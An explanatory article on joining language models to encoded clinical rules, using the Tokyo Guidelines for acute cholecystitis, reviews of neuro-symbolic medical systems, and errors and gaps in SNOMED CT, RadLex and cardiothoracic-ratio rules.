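Acute cholecystitis is a sudden inflammation of the gallbladder, usually because a gallstone blocks its outlet. Most of the evidence for it reaches the doctor as words and numbers (symptoms, blood tests and scan reports), whereas a rule for grading retinopathy needs a detector that finds lesions in a photograph. A language model can read the evidence for cholecystitis and recommend a treatment, but it may ignore the criteria that doctors use, so developers have tried several ways of making it follow a written guideline.

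### One patient and the Tokyo Guidelines

Doctors in many countries diagnose and grade acute cholecystitis with the Tokyo Guidelines 2018 (TG18). Ekingen and Ucdal (2026), in *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, encoded these guidelines for a system built on language models. One of their invented cases is a 72-year-old woman who has had severe pain in the upper right abdomen for four days. The diagnosis depends on three groups of signs:

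| Group | Any one of these counts | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| A: local inflammation | Pain, tenderness or a mass in the upper right abdomen, or Murphy's sign (pain on breathing in while a doctor presses there) | Pain and a mass |
| B: general inflammation | Fever above 38 °C, C-reactive protein of at least 3 mg/dL, or more than 10,000 white blood cells per μL | 39.2 °C, 24.5 mg/dL and 22,400 |
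| C: imaging | For example, a gallbladder wall at least 4 mm thick, or fluid around the gallbladder | 8 mm, with fluid |

Acute cholecystitis is suspected when a patient has one sign from A and one from B, and definite when the patient also has one from C. This patient has signs from all three, so the diagnosis is definite.

The next step is to grade its severity. The disease is Grade II if the white cell count is above 18,000, there is a mass, symptoms have lasted more than 72 hours or the local inflammation is marked. The woman meets all four criteria. But she is also confused, needs a drug to maintain her blood pressure, and has a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL (the limit is 2.0) and 89,000 platelets per μL (the minimum is 100,000). Any one of these signs of organ failure makes the disease Grade III, so a program has to check for Grade III first. For a patient this ill, the guideline recommends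 supporting the failing organs, urgently draining the gallbladder, and removing it later.

As with measurements from a scan, the rules can produce a wrong result if the facts entered are wrong or incomplete. If a language model missed a high creatinine result that was another patient's only sign of organ failure, the rules could assign Grade II and allow early surgery.

### Four ways to join rules to a language model

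Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, distinguish four designs, which would handle the 72-year-old woman as follows:

- **Rules in the prompt.** The model receives the TG18 criteria along with the case. It can still misapply them.
- **Retrieval from a knowledge graph.** The graph stores linked facts, such as "Grade III → urgent drainage". A program looks up those that fit the case and adds them to the prompt, but the model makes the decision.
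- **A fixed output format.** The model fills in a form with fields such as "creatinine: 2.4", which another program then processes.
- **Repeated checking.** A program compares the model's answer with the rules. If the model answers "Grade I", the program returns the answer with the reason for rejecting it, and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the system gives no answer.

Gorenshtein and colleagues rank the fixed format as giving rules the least authority, because the receiving program usually accepts the form without checking it. But the same form can give the rules full authority if a program calculates the grade from it.

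A checker also does not have to use logic. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) uses a language model that reads a guideline and answers YES or NO to whether a diagnostic step complies. This model can misread the guideline, just as the model it checks can.

### 29 correct answers out of 30

Ekingen and Ucdal's system combines several of these designs. It gives each case to two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with the TG18 criteria in the prompt. Each model outputs an answer and a confidence level. An arbitration step then compares the answers with a knowledge graph of the guideline and chooses one.

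A gastroenterologist wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical patients, and three senior doctors agreed on the correct answers using TG18. Thirty specialists from four Turkish hospitals, ten from each specialty, took the same test:

| | Average score | Best individual |
|---|---|---|
| System | 96.7% | – |
| General surgeons | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Gastroenterologists | 78.7% | 90.0% |
| Emergency physicians | 71.0% | 83.3% |

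The best surgeon answered only one fewer question correctly than the system. The specialists could not consult references, whereas the system had the guideline that determined the correct answers. As with the malaria system's ontology score, the test partly measured agreement with the system's own rules. Ekingen and Ucdal acknowledge this and interpret the result as better adherence to the guideline, not general superiority over doctors. Giving the doctors a copy of TG18 would have made the comparison fairer.

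Even a system that applied the guideline's diagnostic criteria perfectly would misdiagnose some patients. *Advances in the management of acute cholecystitis* reports a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 97% for the criteria, which TG18 kept from the 2013 edition. *The Association of Liver Enzymes With Acute Cholecystitis* cites accuracies of only 81 to 83%. The test also went well beyond these criteria, as only 13 of the 30 questions were about acute cholecystitis and the others covered conditions such as gallbladder polyps, cancer and complications of surgery.

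Ekingen and Ucdal did not test either language model without the rules, so the study cannot show what the rules added. The two models independently chose the same, correct answer to 27 questions, so each would have scored at least 90% without the knowledge graph or the arbitration step. Those two steps can therefore account for at most two of the 29 correct answers. The criteria in the prompt may have helped more, but the models may also have learned TG18 in training.

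The checker rejected two proposed answers. One graded a patient as Grade I despite a white cell count above 18,000, and the other recommended immediate surgery for an unstable Grade III patient. Both rejections are useful, but the paper does not report whether they changed the final answers. It describes the check as a hard constraint, but the published prompts instruct a language model to look up the rules and weigh any violations, which would make the constraint soft if the system works that way.

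The system's one wrong answer recommended early surgery for a 58-year-old man with Grade II disease and several other illnesses. The panel preferred to drain the gallbladder first. Ekingen and Ucdal call this a value judgement rather than a misapplied guideline. But according to *Reappraisal of Real‐World Management of Acute Cholecystitis in Elderly Patients*, TG18 recommends immediate surgery for Grades I and II only for patients who score 2 or lower on a standard scale of fitness for surgery, on which higher scores mean worse fitness. The man scored 3, so a checker with that limit would have rejected the answer. The knowledge base, as Ekingen and Ucdal describe it, states the limit for Grade I but refers only to "low-risk" patients for Grade II, which may be why the error got through.

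Some of the paper's figures conflict. It describes a single error, but its results by disease show one on gallbladder cancer, one on complications of surgery and none on acute cholecystitis. It also reports 172 errors by the specialists, but the figures for the three groups add up to 204.

### Where the review's 21.9% comes from

Gorenshtein and colleagues looked for studies that compared such systems with a baseline, usually a language model without rules. They found 21 studies of rule-assisted language models in medicine, 14 of which reported a numerical comparison. The median improvement was 21.9%, and it was larger in designs that gave the rules more authority:

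| Design | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Fixed output format | 9% |
| Rules in the prompt | 16% |
| Retrieval from a knowledge graph | 26% |
| Repeated checking | 40% |

This pattern is weak evidence that checking works best, because the designs were tried on different tasks with different models. The 40% can be reproduced from just four studies in the review's table, with improvements of 5, 20, 59 and 61%. Only the sleep disorder study, with the 20% improvement, involved diagnosing patients. The others involved answering exam questions or extracting information from medical records. The largest improvement, from 55% to 88.3% accuracy, was measured against a different language model, BioFalcon, so the rules were not the only difference.

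The review is also inconsistent about risk of bias. Its text rates all 21 studies as high risk, but its table gives only six that rating. Nine studies tested their system on independent data. The review reports improvements of up to 125.6%, but the score in one study rose from 0.27 to 0.88, an increase of 226%.

Most of the language models were old by late 2026. Versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were the most common, followed by Meta's Llama models. Their age matters because the review reports relative improvements, and the largest possible relative improvement shrinks as baseline accuracy rises. A model that is right 55% of the time can improve by up to 82%, but one that is right 90% of the time can improve by at most 11%. A model as accurate as those in the cholecystitis study therefore could not improve by the review's median of 21.9%.

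Systems with repeated checking took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, and one study reported a hundredfold increase in cost. Even with a knowledge graph, one system produced the claim that exercise causes sepsis. In another, the symbolic part could not use the phrase "liver gunk" because it matched no medical concept.

### Complete traces for 20,160 patient-disease pairs

A rule layer may be worth having even if it does not improve accuracy, because it can record how a system reached its advice. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes an engine that produces such records. The engine explains the scores of an earlier program without changing them. That program, presented in *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), scores how well a patient's data fit diseases such as dengue,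 malaria and influenza.

For one patient, the data included concentrated blood and a slightly low platelet count, both of which supported dengue. Nobody had recorded a test for the dengue protein NS1. The engine's recommendation follows from two premises:

```
premise 1:   important evidence for dengue is unobserved
premise 2:   the approved list of actions includes an NS1 test
conclusion:  recommend an NS1 test
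```

The trace also names the rule and gives a reason for the step. A language model can rewrite the result in ordinary prose, but Das did not evaluate these rewrites.

Das checked the exported traces for 6,720 patients, each with three candidate diseases, and all 20,160 traces contained the required fields. Das writes that the results establish "structural and implementation auditability, not clinical correctness or utility". An auditor can trace each recommendation to a rule and the patient's data, but the rule may be medically wrong.

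The engine normally distinguishes a finding that nobody measured from one that was measured but that the knowledge base only partly represents. In an experiment in an extended version of the paper, Das treated some of the partly represented findings as missing, and the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 traces. In ten dengue traces, advice to rest and drink fluids replaced urgent medical review. A trace can list its premises, rule and conclusion in either version, so checking only that it is complete would not show which advice was safe.

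### Do stronger models still need the rules?

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its system, VerClin, turns guidelines into executable rules and checks which ones apply to a patient. Each condition in a rule can be true, false, unknown or subject to conflicting evidence, so a contradiction in one record does not block the rest. Language models acting as specialists then review the matching guidelines, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer.

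The team compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 given the five most relevant guideline texts. HealthBench scores answers against lists of criteria, while the LLMEval-Med figure is the share of answers rated usable:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 alone | With guideline texts | VerClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 cases) | 37.6 | 45.7 | 50.4 |
| HealthBench Professional (525 cases) | 41.2 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
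| LLMEval-Med, part (211 cases) | 79.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

Plain text gave most of the improvement on the two HealthBench tests and all of it on LLMEval-Med. VerClin added 4 to 5 points on HealthBench, but this includes the effect of both the rules and the specialist reviews. The guidelines came from benchmark material, including HealthBench scoring criteria for cases outside the test set. The team also corrected the rules using failures on the target benchmarks, and describes the results as fitted to those benchmarks. The improvement may be smaller with ordinary hospital guidelines.

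The ablation suggests that the logic depended heavily on the language model. When Fan and colleagues stopped a language model from judging conditions the logic had left unknown, the score on HealthBench Professional fell to 65.6, below the 69.9 for plain text. VerClin also does not check the final answer. Its trace shows why a guideline matched the patient, but GPT-5.2 could still write an answer that does not follow from that guideline.

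Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, isolated rule execution more cleanly. They gave a language model and an ordinary program the same facts about lung cancer patients, including disease stage. Each chose a treatment scenario from the guideline, and the team compared the choices with scenarios extracted from clinicians' plans. The program matched 79.9% of the clinicians' scenarios. The language model matched 59.5% with the guideline's rules in its prompt, and 58.3% when it also reasoned step by step.

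This is good evidence that a program can apply explicit rules better than a small language model. But Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash made few mistakes on the cholecystitis questions when their prompts included the criteria, so the gap may be much narrower for stronger models.

The program's advantage also depended on its inputs. In another experiment, it matched 67.0% of the scenarios when a language model filled in a structured form and made a separate attempt at staging. This fell to 24.7% when the program received a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage, although the rules were the same. A stronger model could therefore make a rule layer more accurate by extracting information from the notes more accurately, while leaving fewer mistakes for the rules to correct.

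Stronger models can also reduce the work of writing rules. One expert system in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review took 18 months of expert work. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft their rules, then tested and reviewed the code themselves. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 translated British guidelines into rules, and clinicians checked each translation for errors and invented content.

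GPT-5.6 Terra, the most recent model in these comparisons, was used in a system that selects body structures for 3D medical images. *MedVA* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's selections with and without an ontology check on four requests. The check changed nothing in one, split a broad term into specific parts in two, and added the coronary arteries in the fourth. These changes made the selections more detailed, but the test did not involve diagnosis and is too small to estimate accuracy.

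None of these studies tested a model of the GPT-6 generation on diagnosis with and without a rule checker. A suitable experiment would give the same model real patients' notes without the guideline, with its text in the prompt, and with both the text and a checker. For patients who had surgery, examination of the removed gallbladder could provide a reference diagnosis independent of TG18. The experiment would need far more than 30 cases. If the model were right 97% of the time, 30 cases would contain about one error for the checker to catch, and 1,000 would contain about 30. Researchers would also need to count the correct answers that the checker rejected, since even a few could cancel out the benefit.

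## When the encoded medical knowledge is wrong, incomplete or out of date

Small, new knowledge bases can have gaps, such as those in the cholecystitis system's rules for Grade II disease, or doubtful axioms, such as the malaria system's on P. vivax rings. Large, established ontologies also contain errors.

### False and missing links in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT's hierarchy consists of is-a links, which mark one concept as a kind of another. In *An Automated Approach for Identifying Erroneous IS-A Relations in SNOMED CT*, Hu, Shi and colleagues compared the names of linked concepts to find false links. If a difference in wording between the two names usually runs in one direction, their program flags the few links where it is reversed. It flagged 52 links in the March 2022 US edition, and a physician confirmed that 41 were false. The physician found another 26 false links among 48 for which neither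 direction was more common. The total was 67 false links among some 3.7 million direct and indirect ones, but the method finds only errors that show up in the names.

One of the 67 made "dissection of cerebral artery" a kind of "dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery". A dissection is a tear that lets blood into the artery's wall, while an aneurysm is a bulge, and not every torn artery bulges. A reasoner would nevertheless conclude:

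```
patient12 has a dissection of a cerebral artery
every dissection of a cerebral artery is a dissecting aneurysm   (false)
therefore patient12 has a dissecting aneurysm of a cerebral artery
```

The inference is valid and contradicts nothing, so the reasoner reports no problem.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured what such errors do to searches of about 7 million US patients' records. A search for a condition also returns patients with any condition below it in the hierarchy, so a false link adds patients and a missing one loses them:

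| Search | Faulty link | Patients found | With the link corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of the knee | Osteoarthritis of the knee missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Peptic ulcer without bleeding or perforation | Stomach ulcer of the same kind missing | 24,122 | 100,349 |
| Cerebellar gait | Cerebellar ataxic gait missing | 33,246 | 33,249 |
| Dissecting aneurysm of a cerebral artery | Dissection wrongly included | 345 | 5 |
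| Closed wound of the head | Closed head injury wrongly included | 201,061 | 193,926 |

The calculation for false links removes everyone who has the wrongly included condition, even patients who have both conditions, so the correct number of aneurysms may be higher than 5. The effects of incorrect links vary widely. One missing link excluded 93% of the patients with knee arthritis, and another excluded three people with an unsteady gait.

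Missing links are much more common than false ones. An earlier program by the same group proposed 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which suggests that nearly 2,900 were actually missing.

The share of concepts found faulty depends on where auditors look and what they count as a fault. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* reviews audits that grouped concepts with similar structure, on the theory that small groups contain more mistakes. Among SNOMED CT's procedures, 15.4% of concepts in small groups had errors, compared with 8.8% in large ones. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports a potential issue in 38 of 58 Canadian concepts for CT scans (66%). A single auditor reviewed the concepts and classed none as medically incorrect, and most of the faults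 were incomplete or inconsistent entries.

Auditors can also disagree about whether a link is false. SNOMED CT placed "bilateral congenital dislocation of hip" under "congenital dislocation of right hip", which *FEDRR* treats as a probable error. The link is wrong if the broader concept means that only the right hip is dislocated, but correct if it means that the right hip is dislocated, whether or not the left one is too.

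### Findings that have no term

Before a rule can use a finding, the ontology needs a term for it. Huckhagel, Stadelmann and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the applicability of the RSNA radiology lexicon (RadLex) in high-grade glioma*, collected 160 terms from 20 German MRI reports on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and looked for each in RadLex:

| Match in RadLex | Share of terms |
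|---|---|
| Exact | 76.9% |
| Synonym, or several possible matches | 5.6% |
| Only by combining entries | 13.1% |
| None | 4.4% |

The terms without a match included "garland-like enhancement" and "blood–brain barrier disruption". Coverage was lower in the earlier studies that Huckhagel and colleagues cite, at 84% for chest CT reports and 67% for a large set of report templates.

RadLex also had no way to record a tumour's exact size. Its finest scale ends at "20 mm or greater", so a tumour that grows from 20 to 60 mm stays in the same category. A developer can add a numerical property, as in the rule for heart width, but then has to maintain that extension separately.

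SNOMED CT does better on diagnoses and names of tests. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology* reports that SNOMED CT had matching terms for 98.3% of patients' main complaints, 99.9% of diagnoses and all imaging tests. But a term for a chest CT scan does not describe what the scan shows. *Developing a RadLex-Based Named Entity Recognition Tool for Mining Textual Radiology Reports* found that 28% of the terms a RadLex-based program missed in radiology reports matched neither RadLex nor a dictionary based largely on SNOMED CT.

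Even a complete medical vocabulary would not include the rules for using it. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) describes a system that re-examines a language model's uncertain answers to medical questions. Re-examination raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points with relevant SNOMED CT content, compared with 0.2 points without it. Many of the remaining errors concerned treatment, which depends on guidelines that SNOMED CT does not encode.

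### One heart, two ratios

The rule that a heart is enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest has a well-known exception for X-rays taken from the front. For a standard film, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the X-rays enter from behind. If the patient cannot stand, staff usually take the X-ray from the front, with the detector behind the back. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it is then farther from the detector and casts a wider shadow, as *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* explains.

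The size of the effect follows from simple geometry:

shadow width = true width × (source to detector) / (source to object)

Suppose a patient's heart is 13.6 cm wide and the chest 28 cm, and the widest part of the chest is 12 cm from the detector on both films:

| | Standing film | Bedside film |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray source to detector | 180 cm | 100 cm |
| Heart to detector | 8 cm | 16 cm |
| Heart's shadow | 13.6 × 180/172 = 14.2 cm | 13.6 × 100/84 = 16.2 cm |
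| Chest's shadow | 28 × 180/168 = 30.0 cm | 28 × 100/88 = 31.8 cm |
| Ratio | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The rule classifies the heart as normal on one film and enlarged on the other, although both outlines are perfect.

To exclude bedside films, a developer has to add two conditions to the rule:

```
ChestXray(?x) ^ imageOf(?x, ?p) ^
projection(?x, BackToFront) ^ posture(?x, Upright) ^
heartWidthCm(?x, ?h) ^ chestWidthCm(?x, ?c) ^
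swrlb:divide(?r, ?h, ?c) ^ swrlb:greaterThan(?r, 0.5)
   -> PatientWithEnlargedHeart(?p)
```

A separate rule for the exception would not work, because SWRL rules cannot retract a conclusion inferred from another rule. The new version yields no conclusion about bedside films, or about standing films with no recorded projection.

Some other logics allow default rules, which apply unless evidence shows an exception. A default rule would conclude that the heart is enlarged if the cardiothoracic ratio exceeds 0.5 and nothing indicates a bedside film. If somebody later recorded that the film was taken at the bedside, the program would withdraw the conclusion. This works for unlabelled standing films but misjudges unlabelled bedside films. The choice between the two kinds of rule therefore depends on how well a hospital labels its films and on which mistake is worse.

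*Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* lists shallow breathing and chest abnormalities among the things that distort the ratio. Suppose the rule requires five conditions, such as a full breath, and each holds for 90% of films independently of the others. The rule then applies to only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of films, and the patients it leaves out are often the sickest. Covering them requires separate limits for the other combinations of conditions, but five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations, and few hospitals have enough patients in each to set a limit.

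Caveats also get lost when a paper is turned into a rule. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* applied the 0.50 limit to bedside films but warned that the values were inputs for machine learning, not definitive measurements of an enlarged heart. A developer who copied only the limit would treat those values as diagnoses. Medical papers contain mistakes as well. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* correctly warns that bedside films exaggerate the heart, but attributes this to the heart being closer to the detector, when it is actually farther away.

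### Experts who set the limit elsewhere

Doctors do not all accept 0.5 as the upper limit of normal, even for standard films. *Radiographic determination of cardiomegaly using cardiothoracic ratio and transverse cardiac diameter* lists several conflicting limits and notes that different editions of the same book sometimes disagree. One manual calls a ratio of 0.45 to 0.55 mild enlargement and anything higher moderate to severe. Other publications accept ratios of up to 0.60 as normal in newborns and the elderly. A system could therefore classify the heart of an 80-year-old with a ratio of 0.57 as normal or as moderately to severely enlarged, depending on which source its developer used.

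Publications from the 1980s suggest that a cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55 may be normal for Black and Asian people. Encoding that limit would be risky because, if heart disease was more often untreated in the groups that researchers measured, the higher limit would hide it.

A better limit might not resolve the dispute. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* compared the ratio with heart size on MRI and found no single limit with good accuracy. Ratios between 0.45 and 0.55 did not reliably indicate the heart's size. The patient in the earlier SWRL example had a ratio of 0.524, which is in this range, so the most accurate output would have been "uncertain", which the rule could not give.

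Some disagreements over how to classify a condition are about purpose rather than facts. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* gives the example of whether diabetes in pregnancy should count as diabetes. A researcher studying lifelong diabetes might exclude it, while a maternity clinic would need to include it, so one hierarchy cannot suit both unless each user can adjust it.

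### When a criterion changes

A small revision to the seven-point checklist for melanoma changed how it classifies 13 of the 128 possible combinations of signs. The original version calls a lesion suspicious at 3 points, while the revised one needs only a single sign. The combinations that change from "not suspicious" to "suspicious" are three with one major sign, four with one minor sign and six with two minor signs.

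A clinic that adopted the revision would have to change more than the rule:

- **Past results.** Every lesion that the old rule cleared needs another check, unless it had no signs at all. If the clinic stored the signs, a program can find the affected patients in seconds. If it stored only "not suspicious", it has to analyse the images again.
- **Trained networks.** A network that learned to predict signs through the old rule has to be retrained. A bottleneck model that learned the signs from expert labels can keep them, because only the final calculation changes.
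- **Thresholds for the signs.** Suppose a network wrongly reports each absent sign 5% of the time, independently of the others. It would flag about 3% of lesions without any signs under the old rule and 30% under the new one. A revision that works for doctors may therefore require a more accurate network.

The vocabulary changes too. Lee and colleagues counted 32,800 concepts that SNOMED CT's maintainers had retired as ambiguous by December 2025, and 9,041 retired as outdated. Old patient records still contain retired concepts, some of which have no current equivalent, so a rule written only with current concepts can miss patients whose records use the retired ones.

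Guidelines can change a good deal between editions. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 editions of a German-language guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, and found 30 substantive changes, five of them in diagnosis and staging. A program that followed the 2021 edition perfectly would therefore have been partly out of date by 2025.

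### The same mistake for every exception

If an axiom is false, a hard constraint enforces it for every patient it covers. Suppose a developer builds the false axiom that every dissection is an aneurysm into a network whose final layer gives each parent label a score at least as high as its child's. For a patient with a torn artery but no bulge, the earlier layers might correctly score dissection 0.9 and aneurysm 0.1, but the final layer would raise the aneurysm score to 0.9. More training images would not help, because the better the network recognises dissections, the more consistently the final layer adds false aneurysm diagnoses.

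Averaging the answers of several networks would not help either, since all of them would have the same constraint layer. With a soft constraint, the training images can partly outweigh the axiom if they contain enough counterexamples and the penalty is small. But a developer may have added the constraint because such images were scarce.

Networks without rules also make systematic mistakes, such as relying on the word PORTABLE printed on some X-rays. But a developer can read a false axiom and work out which patients it affects, whereas finding such mistakes in a network usually takes experiments.

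### Correcting a rule and correcting a network

Supporters of symbolic systems therefore reply that explicit knowledge is easier to repair. A developer can delete the false link, record the change under a new version number and rerun the affected cases. A network's weights contain no comparable link to delete, so to stop the network relying on PORTABLE, developers would probably have to collect or alter images, retrain it and check that the new version had not become worse at something else.

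SNOMED CT's history partly supports this reply. Hao and colleagues gathered 812 links that experts had confirmed were missing from editions between 2015 and 2022. By September 2023, the maintainers had repaired 368 of them, or 45%. Of the 67 false links from March 2022, 48 were still there 18 months later. The errors could be corrected, but somebody had to report them, agree on a solution and publish it. Repairs went better when SNOMED CT's scientific director took part in an audit. The director co-wrote one study of specimen concepts, confirmed all the errors it reported and corrected them in later editions.

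The ease of repair also depends on where the knowledge enters the system. Changes to a rule in a filter take effect immediately. If the rule was part of the training loss, changing it has no effect until developers retrain the network, so the system is not much easier to repair than an ordinary network.

Maintaining encoded medical knowledge takes scarce expert time. The revision of the lymphoma guideline ran from February 2024 to October 2025, and a team that encodes a guideline can start only when the new edition appears. RadLex and many other ontologies depend on volunteers. Filice and Kahn note that only a minority of RadLex's terms have definitions, and that an ontology's axioms become harder to keep consistent as the ontology grows.

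### Language models as authors and auditors

Language models could reduce this work, but so far the evidence supports using them to check medical knowledge more than to write it. In August 2025, Knauer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT o4-mini-high to search the medical literature and propose updates to the 2021 lymphoma guideline, before the new edition was public. The models anticipated 37% and 40% of the 30 changes. For diagnosis and staging, each scored only half a point out of five. They often overstated new evidence, and the GPT model cited 12 studies that did not exist. Some of their other suggestions may have been reasonable, because the study judged them only against the experts' edition.

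The same models did better at checking 28 finished guidelines. They found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, as well as several medical errors. One was a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The incorrect formula could have classified a high-risk patient as low-risk, and a developer who encoded it would have repeated the error for every patient. Each check cost less than $0.50 and took 10 to 15 minutes of an expert's time. Nobody searched the guidelines exhaustively by hand, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

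Research on drafting ontologies also suggests that language models can draft entries for experts to review. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025) describes DRAGON-AI, which retrieves relevant text and has a language model propose new entries. In tests on ten ontologies, DRAGON-AI placed concepts in the hierarchy with high precision, but experts rated its definitions slightly below those written by people. Specialists in the subject were better at noticing subtle mistakes, so review still requires expensive experts.

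High scores for judging is-a links can be misleading. In *Using Generative Large Language Models for Hierarchical Relationship Prediction in Medical Ontologies* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that a small open model, OpenChat, reached an F1 score of 0.96 on SNOMED CT's clinical findings. But the incorrect links in the test joined randomly chosen, unrelated concepts. A link between a broken wrist and asthma is much easier to reject than one between a dissection and a dissecting aneurysm, and auditors need to find errors of the second kind.

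Language models also have trouble with SNOMED CT's codes. In a pilot study, *Are Today's Large Language Models Ready to Take Over SNOMED Coding* (Schmid, Salgado and colleagues, 2025), only 31% of outputs had both the right name and the right code. In *Large language models for intelligent RDF knowledge graph construction*, six systems mapped 108 medical terms to an ontology, and the share of proposed matches that were correct ranged from 94% for GPT-4o to 19% for Llama 3.3. All these models are at least a generation behind the best of late 2026, so current error rates may be lower.

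A program can catch an invented code by looking it up, but a real code for the wrong concept passes that check. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that such wrong concepts were about as likely to be too specific as too general. If a model replaces "pneumonia" with "lung infection" when drafting a rule, the rule applies to too many patients, and if it chooses "bacterial pneumonia", the rule misses some. An expert still has to compare the drafted rule with the guideline.
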